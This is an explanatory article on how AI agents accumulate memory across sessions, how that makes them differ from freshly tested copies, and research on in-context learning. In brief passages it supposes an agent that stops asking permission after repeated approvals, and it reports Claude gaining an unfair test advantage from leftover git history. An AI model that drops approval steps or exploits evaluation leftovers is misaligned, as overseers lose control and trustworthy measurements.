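# Persistent Memory and Accumulated Context: How a Long-Running AI Agent Comes to Differ from a Freshly Tested Copy

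## How does a long-running agent differ from a fresh copy of the same model?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. Many agents now keep notes from one session to the next, so two copies of the same model can come to behave differently even though the model itself hasn't changed.

A coding agent that has worked for three months in a company's repository, the shared store of the company's source code and every change to it, might have filled a folder with notes on how to build the software, which tests fail for known reasons, and what the developers have corrected. A fresh copy of the same model in an empty test container, an isolated environment that a tester creates for one task and then deletes, has the task and some tools but no notes.

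Commercial products already work much like the first agent. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, starts each session without the previous conversation in the model's context. According to its documentation, two kinds of file carry knowledge between sessions. Developers write instruction files called CLAUDE.md, and the model writes its own notes, called auto memory, on build commands, debugging insights, architecture, code style and workflow habits. The software loads an index of these notes at the start of every session, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, and the model opens the longer files when a task requires them.

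### Weights, context, harness and state

Training fixes a model's weights, the numbers that define it, and every copy shares them. Anything that makes a long-running agent differ from a fresh copy must therefore reach the model through its context, the text it reads when it produces its next output.

The harness is the software that assembles the context, runs the tools and manages the memory. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. Agent state is everything the harness keeps for the agent outside the weights: notes, saved procedures (often called skills), summaries, and the current context.

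*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark built from sequences of professional assignments, supplies a compact notation. Write θ for the weights, sₙ for the agent's state after n updates, and eₙ for the experience available at that point, meaning the record of actions and their results, plus any feedback. Learning of any kind is then an update U:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

When the weights are frozen, only the second term moves:

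(θ, sₙ) → (θ, sₙ₊₁)

The agent draws each action a from a probability distribution π(a | s), where s is its current state. The weights and harness determine how each state maps to probabilities, so two copies with the same weights and harness share the same π and differ in their state s.

Suppose that in its second week the coding agent runs the company's API tests and they all fail. A developer explains that the tests need a local copy of Redis, a database program, to be running. The command, the failure and the correction make up the experience e. The update adds one line to the agent's notes. In later sessions that line is in the context when the agent has to run the tests, so the agent is much more likely to start Redis first. A fresh copy begins from s₀, which holds only the harness's initial configuration and the task it has just received, so it will probably learn that the tests need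 Redis only after they fail.

A long-running agent differs from a fresh copy of the same model in its stored material, and deleting that material removes the difference. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) states as an invariant that an external store may greatly improve an agent as a system, but the agent's competence without the stored material stays exactly the same. *Learning on the Job* (2026) provides further evidence that the experience is in the store, since stores accumulated by one model kept their value when a different model used them.

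### The experience gap

The experience gap is the difference in score that this accumulated state makes:

G(n) = mean score starting from sₙ − mean score starting from s₀, on the same tasks

The definition uses averages because an agent's results vary from run to run. An agent may pass one task nine times in ten and another only half the time, so a single pair of runs can easily show a difference in the wrong direction.

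Other researchers use the same subtraction under different names. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) defines ΔPₜ as the performance of a "stateful" run minus that of a "reset" run on a matched task. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) run stateful and stateless copies of an agent on the same machine-learning problems in the same order. They score each copy's first solution, its final solution and how early it finds good ones, so a single history yields three gaps between the copies, which can differ. In *PAST-Bench*, Xue, Ding and colleagues (2026) switch an agent's access to its earlier sessions on and off.

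The gap G depends on n, the amount of experience, and more experience can make it larger, smaller or negative. In an experiment in *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, a model with a memory system called Mem0 answered the same 50 questions at intervals as its store took in more training dialogues. After 64 dialogues, the stateful run led the reset run by 7.1 percentage points. It trailed by 10.4 points after 128 dialogues and by 13.9 after 256. Mem0 also kept writing to its store during the test, so the test changed the state it was meant to measure. As a result, the measured gap was slightly off zero even before the first training dialogue, when by definition it should have been zero.

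Xue and colleagues compare an agent's score on a late task with its score on the same task when access to the earlier sessions is switched off. Comparing the coding agent's scores in its third month with those in its first would be simpler, but it would measure something different. As they point out, a later improvement might come from changes to the base model, the software around it or the prompt, or from easier tasks or noise in the grading. They also record how agents score the first time they attempt a type of task, but they don't use that score as the baseline.

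For G to measure experience alone, both runs need the same:

- weights, since a provider that updates the model during the three months has changed θ as well as s;
- harness, including the prompt, the size of the context window and the rule for summarising old context when the window fills up;
- tools, because a command that only one agent can run will look like knowledge that only one agent has;
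- inference compute, the amount of computation the model may spend on a task, together with any limits on time and steps;
- hardware and operating environment.

Compute is on the list because longer reasoning or extra attempts can raise a score without any memory. The last item can matter as much as a change of model. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports tests of one Claude model, with one harness and one set of tasks, under six different limits on computing resources. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. Part of the rise came from fewer crashes, as infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5% of tasks. The rest came from approaches that only work with generous resources, such as installing large software packages. A developer's workstation and a test container with tight limits may well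 differ in this way, and anyone comparing raw scores between them would mistake the effect of extra RAM for an effect of the agent's notes.

Even a well-matched G measures the combined effect of everything the tester wipes, which may include conversation history, tool settings and a database of notes. It does not separate their contributions. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* therefore recommends further baselines, including a run in which the model reads the full history as raw text. If a run with organised notes outperforms that baseline at equal context length, the organisation itself contributes to the gain.

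Many published scores for agents with memory do not measure G. *Continual Learning Exam*, for example, reports completion rates for agents that carry their state from task to task. It notes that isolating the retained knowledge would require a separate matched run, with the harness reset before each task.

### The agent's state and the state of the world

Three months of work also change things outside the agent. The coding agent has merged code, written test scripts, opened accounts and changed settings on the company's servers. *Continual Learning Exam* uses x for the state of the environment, separate from the agent's state, s. A record in an application is part of x, while a summary of that record that the harness has retrieved into the context is part of s.

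Two very similar text files can fall on opposite sides of the line between an agent's own state and the world. A project's CLAUDE.md file usually sits in the repository, where the team shares it through version control, so a fresh copy that opens the repository will load it too. The auto memory sits outside the repository on one machine, so a fresh copy on a colleague's computer gets CLAUDE.md but not the auto memory. One workable test is to ask what a fresh copy would find if someone started it in the same place with its own state empty, and to count whatever it would find there as part of the world.

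The distinction gives a way to split the difference between the deployed agent and the tested one. Let P(s, x) be the mean score from agent state s in world x, with x₀ for the clean test container and xₙ for the company's systems after three months. For a task that makes sense in both places,

P(sₙ, xₙ) − P(s₀, x₀) = [P(sₙ, xₙ) − P(s₀, xₙ)] + [P(s₀, xₙ) − P(s₀, x₀)]

The first bracket is the experience gap, measured in the world where the agent works. The second is what any copy would gain or lose from that world. G also depends on where the tester measures it. Notes about the company's build system help a lot in the company's repository but very little in an unrelated container, where they may only take up space in the context.

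Experiments do not always separate the effect of the agent's retained state, s, from that of its environment, x. In the stateful condition of Qin and colleagues, the agent resumes both its session and its workspace, including code files from earlier problems, while the stateless agent gets a new session and a clean workspace. The gap between the two therefore combines the effects of what the agent retained and the files it left behind, which they acknowledge by listing code reuse among the possible sources of improvement. A tester can also make the opposite mistake and reset s but not x. Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the git history, the log of code changes, left over from earlier trials.

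*Continual Learning Exam* has an option that nearly isolates the second bracket. Each task is a series of five linked assignments, and a tester can start an agent partway through by loading the files that the earlier assignments would have produced. This lets an agent work in the changed world with no experience of the earlier assignments.

### Why tests usually start from s₀

Developers of large language models mostly follow a fixed order, which Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. After training, the developer stops changing the weights. Evaluators, who may work for the developer or a government institute, test the frozen weights, and users receive the same weights until the next release. This process freezes the weights, θ, but not the agent's accumulated memory and context, s. The paper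 warns that evaluations expire, but its warning concerns models that keep updating their weights as they learn, and it treats memory as information lookup.

There are still sound reasons to start tests from s₀. A model has no deployment history before release, and afterward its history differs for each user. Anthropic also advises isolating each trial in a clean environment, because leftover files and cached data can make separate trials fail together or inflate their scores. Resetting an agent also keeps misleading lessons from one problem out of the next, though Qin and colleagues add that it may force the agent to rediscover useful practices and repeat avoidable mistakes.

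Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, observe that developers now run long-lived agents as persistent systems, while evaluators still mostly treat them as newly initialised models. Even with frozen weights, a long-lived agent keeps compressing its history, searching a growing memory store and revising old facts. Some tests let earlier experience affect later choices, but they tend to carry over only part of the agent's state. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds that these benchmarks reset identity, consent and governance at every task boundary, so a permission that a user gives in one task does not carry over to another.

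Learning that changes the weights is a separate case, because wiping the memory store no longer restores the original agent. *ENGRAM* (2026), for instance, fine-tunes a model on an agent's experience and then checks whether the model keeps the skill without retrieving anything from the store. This kind of learning is also much harder to undo. An operator can delete a harmful document from a memory store, but Oxford AIGI notes that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights.

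### What a fresh copy may lack

Local facts are the clearest case, such as the need for Redis, the location of the payment code, and a customer's preferred date format. The model could not have learned them in training because they are private or newer than the model. *Continual Learning Exam* designs its tasks around five forms of transferable knowledge, and local facts make up much of three of them: user context, domain knowledge and data dependency.

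The other two forms (tools and skills, and strategy) are closer to procedures that an agent has worked out and can repeat. In one of the benchmark's ladders, which concerns a processor design, the agent measures a faulty counter by running test programs in simulation, reruns the same cases after patching the design, and later repeats the tests on an older chip. Given time and some trial and error, a capable fresh copy could probably reconstruct such a procedure, but it could not reconstruct a private fact that isn't recorded anywhere it can look.

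Third, a fresh copy may lack knowledge of its own situation, which none of the five forms covers. Over three months, the coding agent may record in its notes which engineer reviews its changes, which branch of the code goes straight to customers, and which actions set off an alert. An agent in an empty container has little information about its situation beyond what it learned in training about agents in general.

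Habits are harder to spot because they may not appear in any single note. Anthropic lists workflow habits among the things Claude Code saves, and its documentation describes memory as context that the model tries to follow but isn't guaranteed to. A habit here is a change in s that makes some actions more likely and others less likely, while π stays the same. If developers have approved the agent's small configuration changes forty times without comment, the agent may eventually note that it doesn't need to ask. A fresh copy given the same change to make might still stop and ask, and an evaluator would record that as the model's behaviour.

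## How does an agent store its experience and bring it back?

The coding agent's one-line note about Redis can affect a later session only after several steps. The harness records the failed test run and the developer's correction. A model picks out what is worth keeping, and the harness stores it in a searchable place. A later process may merge the note with others or delete it. When the agent next has to run the API tests, the harness or the model must find the note and add it to the context. If any step loses the lesson, the long-running agent will run the tests no better than a fresh copy would.

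### Recording what happened

Harnesses differ in how much of an event they save. The memory feature in OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, keeps a fairly complete record. According to OpenAI's *Agent memory*, the software adds each run to a conversation file, which can include the user's messages, the model's messages, tool calls and their results, and the final output. When the session closes, a model reads this file without the system instructions or the working model's reasoning. If the conversation is too long for the context window, the software cuts the middle. A correction made halfway through a very long session could therefore be lost before any model considers whether to keep it.

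Memory Bank, Google's memory service for agents, uses less of the record. Google Cloud's *Generate memories* explains that it extracts memories from text and files but ignores function calls and their responses. Agents typically run tests through function calls, so Memory Bank would process the developer's sentence about Redis but not the test output that prompted it. If the agent had found the cause by itself and never mentioned it in the conversation, Memory Bank could not extract it.

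### Deciding what to write

In some systems, the working model writes notes as it goes. Claude Code's auto memory works this way, as does the optional memory in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. OpenHands' *Persistent Memory* describes Markdown files in which the agent records root causes, environment quirks and project decisions. Other systems write notes in a separate pass. In OpenAI's SDK, a second model turns each conversation file into a summary and a set of compact notes after the session closes.

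The timing of a write affects what gets into the store. When the API tests first failed, the coding agent might well have concluded that its latest change had broken them, and a note written then would have carried the mistake into later sessions. Spark, the memory system that *Learning on the Job* tests, saves memories only after an episode ends, when the agent has feedback on the result. If the model tries to save something earlier, the software acknowledges the request but doesn't commit it.

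Spark also restricts the form of a lesson. Each episode yields one rule that pairs a situation with an action, and a software check makes sure that critical values survive word for word. For the running example, the rule might read:

WHEN every API test fails at once, THEN start Redis locally and run the tests again.

The agent can write this only because the developer explained the cause. If it had learned only that its attempt failed, Spark would have let it record what to avoid, but not what to do, because it could not have verified the right action.

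Developers can also tell a memory system what to look for. Memory Bank keeps only information that fits a list of topics. By default, these are the user's personal information, their preferences, key events and task outcomes, and anything they explicitly ask the agent to remember or forget. A fact about a codebase fits this list poorly, although Memory Bank might save it as a task outcome. A team could also add a custom topic for build problems. OpenAI's sample configuration instructs the memory model to prioritise workflow corrections, verification commands and user preferences, and the Redis correction closely matches the first of these. In the notation of *Continual Learning Exam*, the update rule U depends on the harness and its settings, so two agents with the same weights and the same experience can end up in different states.

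### Indexing the note

The simplest index is a file path. An agent that keeps its notes in a folder might save the lesson as `build/api-tests.md` and find it later by reading the file names or searching for a word. OpenAI's SDK keeps an index file, MEMORY.md, which the agent searches for keywords from its current task. Keyword search works if the task mentions the API tests, but it is less likely to work if a developer asks the agent to check that a change to the checkout page is safe to merge, because the request and the note share no distinctive words.

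Spark stores each rule with a question that a future agent might ask in the middle of a task. Here, that question could be "Why do all the API tests fail on this machine?" The later agent will know only the symptom, so its search is more likely to find the rule if the stored question describes that symptom.

Many memory systems search by meaning instead of by exact words. A separate model converts each stored item into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The software converts the search query in the same way and compares the two lists, usually by the cosine of the angle between them. For a query q and a stored item d:

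cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖) = Σ qᵢdᵢ / (√Σ qᵢ² × √Σ dᵢ²)

The top of the fraction is the sum you get by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Dividing by the lists' vector lengths means that only their directions count. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means no similarity.

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers. If the query were (3, 4) and the Redis note (4, 3), their cosine would be (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A note about a customer's date format at (4, −3) would score (12 − 12) / 25 = 0, so the software would return the Redis note.

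The note closest in meaning to a query may not be the most useful one. A note that the API tests passed on Tuesday may be closer to a query about those tests than the one line that explains how to make them pass.

### Consolidation

After three months the coding agent may have four notes on this subject. In three of them it wrote, in different words, that the API tests need Redis. In the fourth, from week nine, it wrote that the team had replaced Redis in the tests and nobody needed to start it any more. Anthropic's *Dreams* explains that agents write locally and incrementally as they work, so their stores collect duplicates, contradictions and stale entries. Consolidation rewrites the store to deal with them.

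By default, Memory Bank consolidates its memories each time it generates new ones. According to Google Cloud's *Set up Memory Bank*, it first uses embedding similarity, as it does for retrieval, to find existing memories that resemble the new information. A model then decides whether to create a memory, update an existing one, or delete one that the new information contradicts. The week-nine message should lead the model to delete the Redis memory. But Memory Bank compares only memories with the same scope, which is often a single user. If the developer who explained the need for Redis and the one who announced its removal had separate scopes, the outdated memory would remain.

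In OpenAI's SDK, a consolidation agent reads the raw notes from many conversations, opens the fuller summaries when it needs evidence, and writes the patterns it finds into the index and a short overview. Once the number of raw notes passes a limit (128 in OpenAI's sample configuration), the software keeps those from the most recently updated conversations and removes the rest. This clears out facts about old versions of the environment, but it would also remove a lesson from week two that is still true.

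Consolidation can also add claims that were not in the original entries. Spark looks for clusters of related rules and derives more general ones from them. From the Redis rule and two similar ones, it might infer that every integration test in the repository needs a local service running. That would save time on a new set of tests if it were true and waste time if it were not. Repeated rewriting can damage a store as well as tidy it, and how much damage it does has to be measured.

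Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Disuse*, describe a system called Hippocam that consolidates without discarding the originals. It divides an agent's work into nested intents, each with a purpose and conditions for ending it. "Get the API tests passing" might sit inside "release the payment change". The procedure then runs as follows:

1. When an intent ends, a helper model replaces its messages with a single message that gives the outcome, the supporting evidence and any lessons.
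2. As work moves on, another helper merges older messages of this kind, with less detail each time. It separates the story of what the agent did from the knowledge the agent gained.
3. Each merged message keeps the messages it replaced as branches of a tree. The agent has a recall tool that opens the branches one level at a time.

Hippocam normally leaves the most recent work unchanged and merges only older work. It has no importance scores and no timer for forgetting. If the agent uses the Redis lesson again, the lesson returns to recent work and goes into the next round of consolidation. Otherwise, it gradually loses detail. The original exchange with the developer stays in the tree, but the agent will look for it only if something in the top-level summary suggests that it exists.

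### Choosing which notes to retrieve

A store usually holds far more than a harness can usefully put into the context, so it has to rank the candidates. An influential scoring rule comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), in which Park and colleagues simulated a small town of 25 characters, each with a growing list of memories. The score of a memory is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × recency + w₂ × importance + w₃ × relevance

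Recency falls exponentially with the time since the character last retrieved the memory. A language model rates importance on a scale from 1 (e.g. brushing teeth) to 10 (e.g. a breakup). Relevance is the cosine similarity between the memory and the current situation. Park and colleagues rescaled each quantity to between 0 and 1 and set all three weights to 1.

Suppose that the coding agent is about to run the API tests, has three candidate notes, and has room for two.

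| Note | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a colleague renamed a folder this morning | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| B: the API tests need Redis | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| C: the API tests take ten minutes | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

The harness retrieves B and C and leaves out A. It retrieves the Redis note despite its age because the note is important and relevant.

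If a developer doubles the weight on recency, the scores become 2.3 for A, 2.1 for B and 2.2 for C. The harness now retrieves A and C, and the agent runs the tests without the note about Redis. The store is the same in both cases, so a matched comparison has to keep the retrieval settings fixed along with the rest of the harness.

The recency term also favors memories that the harness already retrieves often. Each retrieval makes a memory count as recent again, so the harness is more likely to pick it next time, while unused memories fall further down the ranking. This works well for habits and daily routines, but it makes the harness less likely to retrieve a lesson the agent needs only twice a year, such as how to renew a security certificate.

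Spark instead ranks rules by combining relevance with an estimate of trust, which rises or falls as agents report whether a retrieved rule helped them. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank* can return everything stored for a user or only the items most similar to the query. Google's toolkit for building agents matches keywords by default but can instead use Memory Bank or vector search over raw transcripts.

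### Placing notes in the context

When a new conversation begins, OpenHands loads its memory files into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context. The model then doesn't have to look for the lesson, but the files take up space in the context in every session, including the many that have nothing to do with API tests.

At the other extreme, Spark's test harness never inserts memories automatically. At the start of a conversation, the model receives one reminder about when to search, and after that it sees only the memories its own searches return. This keeps the context small, but it depends on the model searching at the right moment, and an agent that believes it already knows how to run the tests may not search.

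OpenAI's SDK takes a middle course. The harness inserts a short overview of useful tips, user preferences and available memories into the prompt. If something looks relevant, the agent searches the index for keywords, and it opens the detailed summary of an earlier conversation only if it needs more. In the case of the Redis lesson, an overview that mentions API test setup would prompt the agent to look further, but one only about coding style probably would not.

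OpenAI tells agents to treat memories as guidance and to trust the current environment when the two disagree. By default, an agent that finds a stale entry can also correct the index during the same run. After week nine, an agent that read the old note and then saw the tests pass without Redis could correct the note then.

An agent can lose a lesson during recording, writing, indexing, consolidation, retrieval or placement. If each of these six steps independently preserved a lesson 90% of the time, the lesson would reach the model only 53% of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). A small experience gap may therefore mean that the agent had little to learn, or that its harness lost much of what it learned.

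### How the main designs compare

Designers have combined these steps in several ways, which differ mainly in what a design keeps, what it rewrites, and what the agent can find again.

| Design | What it keeps | What it rewrites | What the agent can find again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full log | Every message and tool result | Nothing | Anything, if a search reaches the right passage |
| Recent-only buffer | The latest messages | Nothing, or a running summary of older ones | Only what is still in the buffer |
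| Vector store | Short facts or passages with their embeddings | Single entries, if the system consolidates | Items whose meaning resembles the query |
| Layered memory | A small working set in the context, the rest outside it | The working set and summaries of older messages | Older material, when the model requests it |
| Plain files | Whatever the model wrote down | Any file the model may edit | Whatever a file name, keyword or index leads to |
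| Skill library | Procedures, as instructions or code | A skill, when a better version appears | Skills whose description fits the task |

A full log would contain the whole Redis episode, but the agent would have to interpret it again each time. A buffer of recent messages would lose the episode within days. Compaction reduces that loss within one session by replacing the older part of a long context with a summary. OpenAI's *Building Reliable Agents with Memory and Compaction* distinguishes compaction, which lets the current run continue, from memory, which gives later runs a better start.

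Layered memory goes back to MemGPT (2023), which borrowed an idea from operating systems. A computer with too little fast memory moves data to and from the disk so that programs can use more data than fits in fast memory. MemGPT treats the context as the fast memory. The context holds the instructions, a small section that the model can edit, and a queue of recent messages. An archive and the complete message history are stored outside it. The model calls functions to save text, search these outside layers, and bring back results a page at a time. When the queue nears its limit, the software adds a warning to the context, and the model can then save what matters before the oldest messages are removed. If the model didn't act on the warning, the Redis exchange would drop out of the context, but the model could still search for it in the history.

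OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, keeps its memory in Markdown files that the agent edits. People can read and correct these files without special software. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the company chose files because they suit models that already work with files all day. But a careless edit can destroy the only copy of a lesson. Wiki-style systems reduce this risk. AAIF's *Agent memory* describes one pattern in which a model maintains linked summary pages and keeps the source documents separate.

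Skill libraries store ways of doing things. They are usually traced to Voyager (2023), an agent that played Minecraft. Voyager wrote a small program for each new ability, checked that it worked, and saved it under a description so that the agent could find and reuse the program later. A coding agent could save its Redis lesson in the same way, as a script that starts Redis, waits until it is ready and runs the tests. Later sessions could then run the script instead of interpreting a note, though the script would break if the team moved the tests.

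More recent systems often store a skill as a document or a folder. Among the examples in *Learning on the Job*, AutoSkill extracts skills from records of past interactions and tracks their versions, Trace2Skill combines many labelled runs into one skill document, and Memento-Skills develops whole folders of executable skills. Commercial toolkits also load skills selectively. For large collections, OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* recommends that the model first read an index and then load only the skills it needs.

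### What deployed products do in late 2026

Most products combine several of these designs. Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, uses plain files with a version history. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, each session starts with a fresh context, and a developer can attach up to eight memory stores to it. Each store holds up to 10,000 text documents and appears to the agent as a directory. The harness adds a note to the system prompt with each directory's location and a description of its contents, and the model reads and edits the documents with its ordinary file tools.

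A developer can make a store read-only, which suits company standards that many agents consult and none should change. For writable stores, the service saves a new version with every edit, so a developer can see which session changed a document and restore the old text. The service keeps each version for 30 days, and keeps recent versions longer if the document still exists. To keep a version beyond that, a team has to export it before it expires.

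Anthropic calls its consolidation process dreaming. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) dates the announcement to May 6, and the feature was still a research preview in November. A dream takes one memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions. Over minutes or hours, a model merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and looks for patterns across sessions, such as a recurring mistake. It writes the result to a new store and leaves the original unchanged.

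Developers can steer a dream with general instructions. Anthropic's sample tells the model to focus on coding-style preferences and to "ignore one-off debugging notes". The Redis correction came from a single debugging session, so a dream with that instruction could easily drop it.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes how developers can either let dreams update memory automatically or review the changes first. Each dream produces a separate store. In the review option, someone inspects the store, then attaches it to future sessions or deletes it. For automatic updates, a developer's program can attach each finished store to the next session without anyone reading it.

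Reviewers will probably catch a false statement more reliably than a missing one. A reviewer who reads only the new store can't tell that the Redis note is gone, so a useful review has to compare the new store with the old one. This is slow when a store contains thousands of documents, and teams that run many agents will be tempted to skip it. Under either arrangement, the original store remains available unless someone has deleted it.

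OpenAI also uses the word "dreaming" for a process in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes three stages in the development of ChatGPT's memory. In 2024 ChatGPT saved facts during a conversation, mostly when a user asked it to. In 2025 OpenAI added a background process that drew on past chats. In June 2026 it began rolling out a rebuilt version that also revises memories as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT has stored, but only after the system has written it, whereas Anthropic's developers can inspect a rewritten store before any agent uses it.

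In OpenAI's Agents SDK, memory is a directory in the agent's workspace. The next run starts with everything in that directory if the developer preserves it, or as a fresh copy if the developer starts an empty workspace. A developer can also let a run read memories without generating new ones, or generate them without reading any.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, builds its memory files in the background once a conversation has been idle for a while. As of May 2026, OpenAI's *Memories* listed the feature as off by default and advised teams to keep any rule that must always apply in the repository's own instruction files. OpenAI's *Chronicle* describes an add-on of the same name that runs additional agents to generate memories from images of the user's screen. With this add-on, Codex could learn about work it took no part in.

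OpenAI also offers a hosted service for long-running agents. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026), the service automatically compacts earlier context as a session nears its limit. Developers can also resume a session where it left off, according to OpenAI's *Agents API*. An agent that stays in one session for weeks accumulates state in its compacted context and files, even without a separate memory store.

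Google's Memory Bank extracts new memories and consolidates them with existing ones in the same request, unless a developer turns consolidation off. Developers can run this process at the end of each session, at intervals, or continuously in the background. They can set an expiry date for memories and inspect past revisions, which show both what the model extracted and the memory's text after consolidation. A team that wants a person to decide what is stored can skip extraction and submit up to five facts at a time directly, which Memory Bank then merges with existing memories.

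Consumer assistants are moving in the same direction. Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI* describes OpenAI's Dots, Meta's Muse and Google's Gemini Spark, which all keep working after the user closes the application. Dots retain context across projects, and Muse keeps details about its user for later tasks. In November 2026 Google gave Gemini users a page where they can view, edit and delete what the assistant has stored about them. They can also check when each item was added or changed, according to WAM's *Google upgrades Gemini with Memory summary* (2026).

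## How can a model learn from its context when its weights do not change?

A stored note can greatly improve the model's answers once it is in the context. Researchers call this in-context learning, which means improving at a task because of material in the context, without any change to the weights.

A language model reads its context as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The same weights can give different answers for different contexts, much as one spreadsheet formula gives different results for different numbers.

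Suppose the coding agent's company runs each service's tests on one of ten machines, numbered 40 to 49, and nobody has written down how it assigns them. The agent's context contains three lines from an old log:

- checkout: machine 48
- login: machine 45
- orders: machine 46

A developer now asks the agent to test the refunds service. The machine number is 40 plus the number of letters in the service's name, so the answer is 47. A copy with the log in its context can work this out, while a copy without it can only guess and will be right about one time in ten. General knowledge does not help, because the rule is invented and does not appear in the training data.

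The model can also learn the rule from other kinds of text. If a developer writes "since Monday, add 50 instead", the model should send the search service to machine 56. If nobody announces the change, the context may show that the search tests failed on machine 46 and ran on 56, and a capable model could infer the new rule from that. Examples, corrections and records of past attempts all act as training data here. If the harness removes the text, the model has to guess again.

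### From a few examples to thousands

Brown and colleagues brought in-context learning to wide attention in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. They gave the model a task with no examples, with one, or with as many as would fit in its 2,048-token window (usually 10 to 100). They never updated the weights. On three-digit addition, GPT-3 was right 34% of the time with no examples, 66% with one and 80% with several. Larger models gained more from examples than smaller ones did.

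GPT-3 could already do some addition without examples, so the examples may have shown it which task to perform more than they taught it to add. Researchers still disagree about how much in-context learning works this way.

Longer context windows let researchers try many more examples. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had a million-token window, hundreds or thousands of examples per task, including up to 997 sentence pairs for translation into Kurdish and up to 8,192 examples of an abstract number puzzle. Performance usually kept rising well beyond the few dozen examples that earlier models could hold, though on some tasks, including mathematics problems, it eventually fell as more were added.

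Two of their findings matter for agents. When they swapped the labels in a sentiment task, so that "positive" meant negative, a few examples could not overcome what the model had learned in training, but many could. They also replaced human-written example solutions with the model's own, keeping only those that reached the right answer, and these worked about as well or better. An agent's record of its own successes could also serve as examples.

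Each additional example also tends to help less as the number of examples grows. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that Gemini 1.5 Pro's performance on tasks with images generally improved log-linearly, meaning that each tenfold increase in examples raised performance by roughly the same amount. GPT-4o also improved on most datasets, but much less steadily.

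### Learning new material from documents

A working agent is more likely to receive a manual, a policy, or a long thread of messages than thousands of neat question-and-answer pairs. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether models can learn from this kind of material. Experts wrote 500 contexts containing knowledge that was very unlikely to be in models' training data. Some were fictional, such as the legal system of an invented country, while others altered real facts or used obscure and very recent sources. Without the context, a model solved fewer than 1% of the 1,899 tasks.

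Even with the context, GPT-5.1, the best of ten models, solved only 23.7% of the tasks, and the average was 17.2%. Models did worst when they had to find a pattern in data or work inside a simulated environment, solving 11.8% of those tasks on average. Inferring the machine rule from a log is a very easy task of this type.

A task counts as solved only if the answer meets all of its criteria, which number 16.6 on average. In one task, the context was the documentation for a fleet of delivery drones, and the user asked the model to bypass safety checks with a function that didn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the function, but its alternative plan left out a mandatory airspace request and didn't specify which drone to send or where.

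Near misses like this are common. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the criteria but solved 22.6% of the tasks. When it failed a task by a single criterion, about three-quarters of the misses involved a local rule, such as a required label or check, rather than a missing fact. None of the twelve methods they tried for retrieving, reorganising or reviewing the material raised the score by more than one point.

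Zhong and colleagues got a larger improvement from a simpler change. They had the model list the context's rules before answering, write a draft, check the draft against the list and repair it. GPT-5.1's score rose to 28.1%. The improvement depended on matching the rules to the task. When the researchers shuffled the lists so that tasks got the wrong ones, the score fell below its original level. *From Context to Skills* (2026) reports a similar gain, from 21.1% to 25.8%, when GPT-5.1 was given skills written from the context. In both cases the rules were already in the context, but the model used them more reliably once they were stated separately.

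All ten models tested in *CL-bench* have successors, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do in December 2026. But newer models do not always score higher. GPT-5.2 solved 18.1% of the tasks, well below GPT-5.1's score. An agent's own history is also messier than a document written by an expert. Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* describes a companion test of 405 tasks built from everyday messages, fragmented notes and activity records, which are closer to what the coding agent would accumulate.

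### Learning from the results of attempts

Much of an agent's experience is a record of what it tried and what happened next. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, put this kind of record into the model's context. The model received a numerical score after each response, and its next prompt contained every earlier response with its score. Responses improved as the record grew. They concluded that the model, with its weights unchanged, was doing reinforcement learning, in which a learner repeats actions that earned high rewards and avoids those that earned low ones.

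Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested that conclusion by altering or removing the scores. A nine-billion-parameter model, Qwen-3.5-9B, repeatedly attempted coding problems and tasks in a text-based science game. In different runs, its record contained true scores, reversed scores, random scores or none at all. Reversed scores should make a reinforcement learner worse, but the model improved almost as much with them as with true scores. Random or missing scores also made hardly any difference.

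A further experiment with six small and mid-sized models kept the attempts in the record the same and changed only the scores. In 59% of the 360 combinations of model and task, the record did not improve performance. In another 37%, it improved performance whether or not the scores were correct. The improvement depended on correct scores in only 4%.

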